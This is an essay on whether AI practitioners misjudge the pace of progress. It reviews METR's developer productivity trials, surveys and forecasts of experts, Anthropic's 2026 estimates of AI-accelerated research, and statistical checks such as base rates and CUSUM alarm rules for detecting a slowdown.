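Retrieval had been through a similar change. Early search systems relied on people to label documents with terms from a fixed list, and researchers argued through the 1960s and 1970s about whether a computer could do as well using the words in the text. In 1972 Gerard Salton reported that an automatic system produced better results than human indexing of medical articles. Lin, Nogueira and Yates describe the acceptance of automatic indexing as a gradual, uphill battle. Someone who only compared better and worse sets of human labels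 wouldn't have discovered that a computer could use the text itself.

As a field grows, it may become harder for it to leave a local optimum. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changes little. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to what they already know, and that new ideas arrive too quickly for any one to gain attention.

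This would help explain how thousands of people can refine one method without finding a better one. But citations measure attention, and a field may keep citing old papers because they are right or because everyone uses the tools they introduced. Although the study follows fields over time, it compares fields of different sizes and doesn't test what growth does to a given field. A large enough gain can also overcome the problem. In retrieval, BERT needed no slow build-up of attention, but a method that starts out worse doesn't have that advantage.

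In the 2000s, speech recognition seemed stuck, and most systems still relied on statistical models developed decades earlier. In a 2010 essay, *Rest in Peas: The Unrecognized Death of Speech Recognition*, the writer Robert Fortner argued that accuracy had stopped improving around 2001, far below human level, and that hardly anyone had admitted it. The next year, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced part of the usual system with a deep neural network and cut errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third.

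Fortner had good reason to say that the old approach was yielding little. The "death" in his title was a forecast, and like the pessimism about neural search, it failed because a different method was about to take over. Speech researchers had long charted their accuracy on common tests, a practice that Kharazmi and colleagues contrast with retrieval. Such a chart makes a flat stretch easier to see, but it can't show how far away a better method is.

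### Plateaus that leave no famous paper

We can't use these cases to estimate how often researchers miss a plateau, since we know about them only because they surprised somebody. Suppose 20 fields level off. In 16 of them, researchers notice within two years and move on, and in the other four, nobody notices until a critic collects the old results and publishes a startling paper. Someone who later looks for examples will find only those four, and may conclude that researchers always miss plateaus, when they missed one in five.

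Music retrieval, where computers identify and classify recordings, is an example of what such a search would overlook. The field has a regular evaluation called MIREX, whose organisers publish the best scores. By 2008 its researchers had noticed that they were failing to improve on certain tasks. They called this a glass ceiling, and according to Kharazmi and colleagues they responded by moving on to new problems. The glass ceiling is much less well known than the retrieval plateau, perhaps because the field's own researchers noticed it in time and left little for others to expose.

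Musgrave and colleagues cite critiques of hype or poor methods from six other areas of computer science, including recommender systems. According to SPE, a 2019 study reproduced seven neural recommender systems and found that six couldn't beat simpler, older methods that had been properly tuned. The list shows that the problem extends beyond search, but it can't show how common the problem is, because critics tend to look where they already suspect trouble and studies that find steady progress attract less notice.

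The list can also undercount plateaus, because one may go undiscovered if nobody compares the old results. A fair estimate would need a sample of fields chosen without knowing how they had fared, and a record of what researchers believed at the time.

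## What practitioners say about the pace, checked against measurement

AI practitioners have left unusually good records of what they believed at the time, in surveys, dated forecasts and an experiment. Some of these beliefs can now be compared with measurements to test whether practitioners tend to perceive more stability than there is. Participants in the best-designed comparison made a different mistake, thinking they had sped up when they had slowed down.

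### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

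The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes, thought they had needed 48, and really needed 71. Outsiders did worse still: 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts predicted savings of 39% and 38%. (Becker and colleagues call this a slowdown, but they mean the developers' work, not the field's progress.)

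The developers had the evidence, because the measured times came from their own records. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, and nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Someone who fixes a bug in 71 minutes with AI doesn't see that it would have taken an hour without it. The developers were good at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, and misjudged only how AI affected those times. Some said that AI made the work take less effort, which may have made it seem quicker.

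The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% longer to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been tiny. Even then, a belief in a 20% saving would have been far off. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects, because the conditions in this study were unusually difficult for AI. The projects were old and complex, and the developers already knew them thoroughly.

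METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had been in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both figures probably understate the saving. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If the newcomers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time on those, their true saving was about 13% rather than 4%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it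 easier to refuse.

METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial is therefore not proof that AI still makes experienced programmers slower. Its finding about beliefs stands, because it concerned what the developers thought about their work in that trial. To measure a tool's benefit, researchers also need people who will work without it. METR had trouble finding them for the second trial, and they will become harder to find as the tools improve. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

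### From one's own speed to the field's

Neither trial measured whether AI progress was getting faster or slower, and a person can be wrong about how much AI helps today but right that it helps more than it did last year. In the first trial, developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by about half. If they overestimate by half every year, the error cancels out when they compare one year with the next, so their sense of the pace is wrong only if the size of the error changes.

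Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics and managers about how AI had changed their work, distinguishing speed from value. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in minutes may have saved a day, but gains little if the chart wasn't worth a day's work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

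Respondents answered the same question for each year. For March 2025, the median answer was 1.3 times the value, and for March 2026 it was 2 times, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents saw themselves speeding up but expected the gains to slow. The multiplier rose by 0.7 in the first year, and they expected it to rise by 0.5 in the second.

The figures may be too high. The first trial was running in March 2025 and found no gain, though it tested other people and measured speed instead of value. METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

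METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the second became more plausible in November, when METR's team was surprised by how much Anthropic had accelerated. People who have learned that AI's help is often overestimated may keep discounting it after it becomes real.

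### Faster than when you started?

The survey question closest to perceived stability dates from 2016, when the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it, or about the same in both. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports that 67% said progress was accelerating, including most of those who had been in the field for a long time and most of those who had been in it for a short time.

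If people had perceived progress as stable, more of them would have answered "about the same". Many of the 67% were probably right, since deep neural networks had recently transformed areas such as speech recognition. But recent advances are easier to remember, and the survey had no measure of progress to compare the answers with. The result is also old. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of the questions, but in the summer before ChatGPT came out.

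The economist Robin Hanson had been asking a similar question informally since 2012. He asked people who had spent at least 20 years in an area of AI how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time, and whether progress had sped up. Most said their area had covered a tenth of the distance or less. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, with later updates) lists nine answers to the question about speed.

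| Year of answer | Faster | About the same | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2013–2014 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2015–2017 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The nine answers Hanson collected from people he happened to meet can't show whether experts gradually noticed the rise of deep learning, because the later respondents worked in different areas from the earlier ones. The three answers from 2012 came from people in analogical reasoning, knowledge representation and reasoning under uncertainty, where deep learning had changed little. Later answers came from other areas, including language and robotics. Hanson himself saw no noticeable acceleration over the previous 20 years when he wrote *AI Progress Estimate* in August 2012, weeks before a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. He thought one could even speak of a deceleration over 30 years, because Judea Pearl's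 1988 book had been such a big advance.

Length of experience made a large difference in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts divided the time each person had spent in an area by the share of the distance to human level that the area had covered in that time, then calculated when the area would reach human level at that average speed. The median was 24 years after 2020 for people with less than ten years' experience and 142 years after 2020 for those with at least 20, though there were only eight people in the second group.

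Both groups could have described the past correctly. Suppose an area advances by 1 unit a year for 15 years and then by 3 units a year for five, and is still 60 units short of human level. A veteran of all 20 years has seen it cover 30 of 90 units, a third of the way, and would expect to wait another 40 years at that average speed. A newcomer who arrived five years ago has seen it cover 15 of 75 units, a fifth of the way, and would expect to wait another 20. Because the veteran's average includes the slow years, extrapolating from it will underestimate progress if the faster pace lasts, while the newcomer will overestimate progress if it doesn't. AI Impacts considered both this explanation and the possibility that newcomers overrate recent progress.

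People may also answer the two questions on different scales. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that someone might give the distance covered as a share of what remains, expect that share to grow exponentially, and still say that progress isn't accelerating. For that person, "no acceleration" would mean steady percentage growth.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Forecasts with dates are easier to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) published the 2016 survey's predictions that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the survey's 32 milestones after ChatGPT appeared. AI had begun to write such essays in 2022, about four years early, but it still couldn't fold laundry. Asterisk found it hard to call the forecasts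 as a whole anything other than "just right", which surprised many people who had read about how much ChatGPT shocked everyone.

Forecasts for 2025 also did reasonably well. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters were unrepresentative of the field. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and at lower cost than human workers by 2030. Those who already expected very fast progress found it easiest to predict a fast year.

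The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has repeatedly surveyed a broader group since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

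This may be nearly the opposite of perceived stability, despite the resemblance. An expert who extended the ECI's straight line would have been about right on the index. Experts whose forecasts fell short must have expected slower progress than the existing trend, either because they predicted a slowdown that didn't come or because they didn't know how steep the trend was. Exponential growth bias could have the same effect. They could still have assumed a constant pace, but one slower than the actual pace.

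The panel's longer forecasts can't be scored yet. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. Those figures leave about half of the probability for something in between, but a reader objected that the summary misrepresented the survey's answers.

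### What the laboratories claimed in 2026

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. It could go faster if Claude also helped with the other 74%, but the index doesn't measure this.

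Anthropic's separate test for the pace is whether AI has sped up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI). Reaching that rate would commit the company to stronger security and closer monitoring. In August it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

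The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the line. No existing measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a yes-or-no test this close to the line conveys little about the pace.

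According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which documents the model's safety tests, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. It found no sustained doubling of the pace that Anthropic could attribute to AI. About six weeks later, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times.

These two results can be reconciled, because the total pace could have nearly doubled without AI alone doubling it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The pace rose by 0.9 times its old value, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. On METR's higher estimates, AI would have doubled the pace by itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, concluded from the report that it probably had.

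The factor of 1.9 is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR's own overall range is 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to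 finish. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can also mislead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's output. His argument depends on the code being as good as before and no more verbose. In METR's first trial, developers using AI produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, but they took longer to finish. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

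### A higher level at the same pace

The claims above confuse how much research AI can do with how fast the field progresses. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but denies that this has to speed up progress. The share of research that AI can do can rise from 1% to 26% while the rate of progress stays the same, because the remaining problems get harder and keeping up the pace takes ever more resources. If researchers become one and a half times as productive but the next improvement takes one and a half times as much work, it arrives no sooner. The field may then need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

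Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. To simplify, suppose each gain in capability leads to another a fifth as large. A first gain of 1 leads to 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 1.25. For a runaway process, each gain would have to produce another at least as large.

When Naam published this on 27 September, the public data supported him. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic had grown more than 26-fold since February, and the best ECI score had stayed on its straight line. METR's report then gave evidence of an acceleration that he couldn't have seen. If the report is right, his claim that there were no signs of acceleration doesn't hold for Anthropic. But his argument against a runaway process still holds, since a pace can double once and then stay at the new level. Naam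 had warned that he might be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

Researchers disagreed about the pace before any measurement could settle the question. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's index steepens. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories, who knew more about their own results but also had a commercial interest in them. The later doubling at Anthropic is closer to what the laboratory researchers expected, but is far from explosive growth.

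Opinion shifted quickly after METR published its report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", and a sceptic who objected that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, though alarmed, also asked for far more and better concrete evidence. Most of the report's key evidence was blacked out, which makes it a noisy signal, and people who changed their forecasts by years because of it may have overreacted, even if they moved in the right direction.

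### Which way the errors run

A result fits perceived stability if practitioners thought the pace was unchanged when measurement shows it had changed. It fits perceived acceleration if they reported a larger speed-up than measurement supports. Eleven of the results fit one of these two descriptions.

| What practitioners believed | What measurement shows | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff expected no substantial acceleration in 2026 | Anthropic's pace rose about 1.9-fold | Stability |
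| Naam saw no acceleration in September 2026 | The same | Stability |
| Developers thought AI saved them 20% of their time in 2025 | It cost them 19% | Acceleration |
| Anthropic's staff felt 12 times as productive | The company's pace rose about 1.9-fold | Acceleration |
| 67% saw progress speeding up in 2016 | No measure to compare | Neither |
| Hanson's experts split 4 to 3 to 2 | No measure to compare | Neither |
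| Technical workers reported rising gains from 2025 to 2026 | No matching measure | Neither |
| Researchers dated 32 milestones in 2016 | About right overall | Neither |
| Forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2025 | About right | Neither |
| The median expert forecast too little progress | The ECI stayed on a steady trend | Neither |
| Anthropic put its speed-up below 2 in August 2026 | Too close to 2 to tell | Neither |

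Two results fit perceived stability, two fit perceived acceleration and seven fit neither. The two that fit perceived stability depend on the same measurement at one company, and at least Naam had no access to the data that contradicted him, so his mistake was not a bias. The two that fit perceived acceleration concern people's own work. A programmer can feel AI's help every hour, but can learn about the field's pace only from releases, charts and other people's reports. The same person could therefore easily exaggerate AI's help and underestimate changes in the field's pace.

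In these records, at least, practitioners show no general tendency to see the pace as stable. But the records all come from years in which AI was advancing steadily or speeding up, so they can't show whether practitioners would miss a measured slowdown.

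## Ways to check one's own sense of pace

AI's recent record can't show whether practitioners would miss a slowdown, so anyone who wants to be ready for one has to test their own judgement. Several checks can help, all of which involve committing to something before the results arrive, such as a probability, a forecast, a set of tasks or a rule for when to raise the alarm.

### Starting from the base rate

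A base rate is how often an event happens in comparable cases, before considering the evidence in the present one. People who ignore it can easily judge an event's probability from the strength of the evidence alone. If a disappointing release is three times as likely after a slowdown as without one, they may put the chance of a slowdown at 75% after such a release, which is correct only if slowdowns are as common as steady progress.

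Suppose instead that 10% of comparable fields have slowed in the past year, or 100 out of 1,000. Suppose also that a release disappoints in 60% of the slowed fields and 20% of the steady ones. Then 60 slowed fields and 180 steady ones have a disappointing release, so the chance that such a field has slowed is 60 out of 240, or 25%. If the same rates apply to the next release, 36 slowed fields and 36 steady ones have two disappointing releases in a row, and the chance that one of these fields has slowed is 50%.

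The second step holds only if the two releases are independent, meaning that one disappointing release doesn't make another more likely, either among steady fields or among slowed ones. Two models built on the same base model aren't independent, and neither are models from two companies that ran short of the same chips. Suppose the second release is a variant of the first and, after one disappointment, disappoints in 90% of slowed fields and 80% of steady ones. That leaves 54 slowed fields and 144 steady ones, so the chance that the field has slowed rises only from 25% to 27%.

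Good releases are evidence too. With these numbers, a good release is half as likely after a slowdown as without one, so it halves the odds of a slowdown. Someone who remembers two disappointing releases from the past year but forgets five good ones would put the chance of a slowdown at 50%, while counting all seven would put it at 3% if they are independent.

### Which cases are comparable?

The 10% has to come from a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the present one. American productivity growth slowed around 1973 and again around 2004. Two slowdowns between 1948 and 2020 average one every 36 years, or about a 3% chance in any given year.

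AI's record is much shorter. The ECI data that Epoch AI tested for a change of pace start in March 2022, and by April 2026 they contained one change, an acceleration. If slowdowns are as common as accelerations, one change in four years suggests a 12.5% chance of a slowdown each year. But this estimate is very uncertain, because a single change in that period is compatible with anything from one change in about 160 years to more than one a year.

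It would also be a mistake to treat the acceleration in three of the four series as three separate pieces of evidence, since all three may reflect the same changes. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers gave models more computing power per answer, relied more on training by reward, and had models write out their reasoning.

Longer records exist for other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers the costs of 53 of them. The price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years, while solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. Trends sometimes broke, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They didn't model the breaks separately, so their method gives no yearly rate for slowdowns. As an invented example, if one technology in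 five had slowed within 20 years, the rate would be about 1% a year.

AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, and five that each advanced one by between ten and a hundred years' worth. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

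These counts can't be used as a base rate for slowdowns, because the researchers were looking for upward jumps. But they suggest a possible source of false alarms, since a field's return to its usual pace after a jump can look like a slowdown.

The table shows how much the choice of class matters for someone who sees the same disappointing releases as before.

| Reference class | Chance of a slowdown in a year | After one disappointing release | After two independent ones |
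|---|---|---|---|
| Technology costs (invented share) | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| American productivity | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| The example above | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| AI index, if half of all changes are slowdowns | 12.5% | 30% | 56% |

None of these classes is clearly right. Productivity figures average over thousands of businesses, whose separate slowdowns partly cancel out, so a single field probably slows more often. The AI index covers the right field but contains only one event. An estimate of 10% is therefore defensible, though towards the high end. A practitioner should choose a class before the next release, then repeat the calculation with another. If the two answers lead to different decisions, the releases haven't settled the question.

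The starting probability also depends on the period, since a 10% chance of a slowdown in a year is about 2.6% in a quarter. Someone who asks every three months whether the field has just slowed, and starts from 10% each time, will raise too many false alarms.

### Dated forecasts, scored later

People easily forget what they expected once they know what happened. To guard against this, a practitioner can write down forecasts at the start of each quarter for the best ECI score three months and a year later, each with a range that should contain the result 95% of the time. When each date comes, they record how far the result was above or below the forecast. A series of results below the forecasts means the field is moving more slowly than the forecaster thinks.

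Forecasts can err in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. To test their own method, they picked dates in the past, forecast costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

Their model also helps with setting the range. It assumes that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks last. If *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock and the forecaster has estimated the constant from *m* years of data, a forecast *τ* years ahead has a standard error of

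*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true pace. If ECI scores behave this way, with shocks of 4 points a year and two years of data, a forecast of 14 points for the next year has a standard error of 4.9 and a 95% range of about 4 to 24. A year at half the old pace, or 7 points, would fall inside that range. A forecaster who would call that year a slowdown has therefore given too narrow a range or is overreacting.

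Scoring forecasts takes patience because a bias may only become clear over many of them. If someone's forecasts are too high by half a typical error on average, it takes 16 independent forecasts for the bias to reach two standard errors above zero. It also helps to score a straight line fitted to the same data. A practitioner who can't beat the line has no special sense of the pace, provided the line isn't a weak baseline like those in information retrieval.

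Forecasts that are easy to score can also leave out what matters. In a discussion with Cotra about AI's speed limit, Narayanan objected that forecasters prefer clear yes-or-no questions, which tend to be very narrow. He suggested that people with different worldviews agree on a set of indicators, gather the data, and then judge whose view fits better.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists signs of a slow and a fast path to AI that could replace people in most work. Signs of the fast path include at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models, agents that work for hours in open settings, and spending on data centres that keeps growing geometrically. According to the essay, if the fast path is real, there should be major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. But one sign is that a new model "consistently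 wows people", which a sceptic and an enthusiast could score differently. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on the wording beforehand and letting a third person do the scoring.

### Old models on frozen tasks

Practitioners often compare a new model with their memory of an old one, or with an old score from a test that has since changed. To avoid both, they can keep a private set of tasks and freeze the instructions, software and scoring. Each quarter, they can then run the newest models and at least two old ones, shuffle the answers, and have someone grade them without knowing which model wrote which.

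The old models act as a control. If their scores change, something other than progress has affected the test. For example, METR's change of software lowered o3's time horizon and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Repeating a test matters as much as keeping it secret, because a single round can't show a change of pace. Narayanan regretted that the American defence agency DARPA never repeated its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. In that contest, automated systems competed to attack and defend software.

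Small collections of tasks are too noisy to show whether gains are shrinking. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 50% can have a random error of up to 5 percentage points. A change in the gain combines three scores and counts the middle one twice, so its error is almost two and a half times as large, or about 12 points. A drop in gains from 20 points to 10 could therefore be due to chance. Nine attempts at each task would cut the error to about 4 points, to the extent that it comes from luck in single attempts. Repeated attempts also help to measure reliability, which Narayanan's group treats as separate from capability.

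Models eventually solve nearly all the tasks in a frozen collection, and the tasks become less like the work people do. Companies also withdraw old models, so at least one of the old models should have weights the practitioner can store. A company may train later models on private tasks sent to its servers.

Live tasks would stay relevant but have the opposite weakness. Cotra described a proposal by the blogger Steve Newman to track what share of real problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, are solved by AI instead of people. As with OpenAI's research tasks, that share could stall while AI keeps improving, because people will hand AI every kind of problem it can solve and be left with the rest.

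### Several series that can disagree

Averaging several measures reduces noise, as Kahn and Rich found when they added pay and consumer spending to productivity, but only if the measures don't all err together. Two common ways of forecasting technology costs often err together. Moore's law extends the trend over time, while Wright's law links cost to the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so getting the same answer from both gives little extra assurance.

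If *n* series are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent series. With a correlation of 0.6, three series are worth less than one and a half, and no number of further ones would be worth two. One series whose errors are unrelated to the others would help more than several similar ones. For AI, it should probably come from outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI would like to add such benchmarks to its analysis but says that the limiting factor is finding ones that span enough models.

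A practitioner also has to decide in advance how to combine the series. Suppose each of four independent series has a 5% chance of showing a false slowdown. Announcing a slowdown when any of them shows one carries a 19% chance of a false alarm. Waiting until all four show one almost eliminates false alarms, but if each series has a 50% chance of showing a real slowdown, all four will do so only 6% of the time. Averaging the standardised gains and applying one rule to the average usually works better.

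### Judgements from people outside the field

Farmer and Lafond note that experts may share the same information, follow one another, or have a stake in the outcome. Outsiders are less affected by these problems, but they also know less about the field. In METR's first trial with programmers, outside economists overestimated the benefit of AI even more than the programmers did. Outsiders are therefore most useful for tasks that require no knowledge of the field.

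A practitioner can check for a slowdown by charting the field's record without a title or dates and mixing the chart with 19 others, made from simulated records that have the same noise but a steady pace. Someone who doesn't know which chart is real then picks the one that slows down most at the end. If the field hasn't slowed, they have only a 5% chance of picking the real one.

The simulated charts correct for people's readiness to see breaks in steady data. The test fails if the real chart stands out for another reason, such as having more uneven steps. Showing ten people the same 20 charts doesn't give ten independent results, because a chart that looks odd to one person will probably look odd to the others.

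Outsiders who can see inside a company may learn much more. Cotra said she would look for evidence such as internal trials of how much AI speeds up employees, and records of AI taking on the work of team leaders or moving large sums of money. Narayanan replied that such evidence would substantially change his views on how suddenly AI could affect the rest of the world. METR later got some of this access in its review of Anthropic.

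### An alarm rule fixed in advance

At some point a practitioner has to decide whether a run of weak results amounts to a slowdown. People tend to decide on less evidence than they planned to wait for, so it helps to settle the rule first. Anthropic's doubling test had a limit fixed in advance, but one reading close to the limit revealed little. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines many readings. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets out the rule and its properties. For a falling rate it is

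S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) − x(t) − k)

with an alarm when S exceeds h. Here x(t) is the standardised gain, the latest gain minus the expected gain, divided by the standard deviation of the gains. S starts at zero. It rises when a gain falls short of expectations by more than k standard deviations, and otherwise falls or stays the same. Because it can't go below zero, good results from years ago can't hide a slowdown now.

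In this invented series, the expected gain is 3.5 index points a quarter with a standard deviation of 2, k is 0.5 and h is 4. The underlying pace drops by one standard deviation, to 1.5 points a quarter, after quarter 4.

| Quarter | Gain | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.9 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
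| 7 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.1 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 1.3 | −1.1 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes two years after the change. No quarter was more than 1.6 standard deviations below expectations, so someone waiting for a single shocking result would have missed the slowdown. S was last at zero in quarter 4, which dates the change to quarter 5. Dividing S by the eight quarters since then and adding k gives an estimated drop of about 1.06 standard deviations, or a new pace of roughly 1.4 points a quarter.

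### False alarms against delay

To detect a fall of one standard deviation, k should be half of that, or 0.5. Bourazas reports that with this setting, no other rule with equally rare false alarms detects such a fall sooner on average. The value of h then determines the balance between false alarms and delay. In *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, Tomak, Bek and Tomak (2015) use the method to check the angle of artificial hip joints and describe an h of 4 to 5 as the usual choice.

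A formula by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average waits. If the rate has fallen by *δ* standard deviations, let *Δ* = *δ* − k and *b* = h + 1.166. The average number of readings before an alarm is then about

(e^(−2*Δb*) + 2*Δb* − 1) / (2*Δ*²)

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, this gives about 338 readings between false alarms and 8.3 readings to detect a fall of one standard deviation. Maghsoodloo (2013) reads similar values, 370 and 8, off a published chart for a slightly higher k in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. The table converts the results to years for someone who takes one reading a quarter.

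| h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a fall of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 12 years | 1.2 years |
| 2.85 | 25 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 85 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 235 years | 2.6 years |

A higher h makes false alarms much less frequent, with only a modest delay in detection. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* considers a rule that responds only to a single reading three standard deviations from the expected value. That rule needs 44 readings on average to detect a change of one standard deviation, while a CUSUM that checks for changes in both directions, with h = 5, needs about 10.

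How far to trust an alarm depends on the base rate of real slowdowns. With h = 4, false alarms occur at about 1.2% a year. If real slowdowns occur at 10% a year and the rule eventually catches them all, roughly nine alarms in ten are genuine. That share falls to about seven in ten if slowdowns occur at 3% a year, the rate suggested by productivity, and to less than half at 1%.

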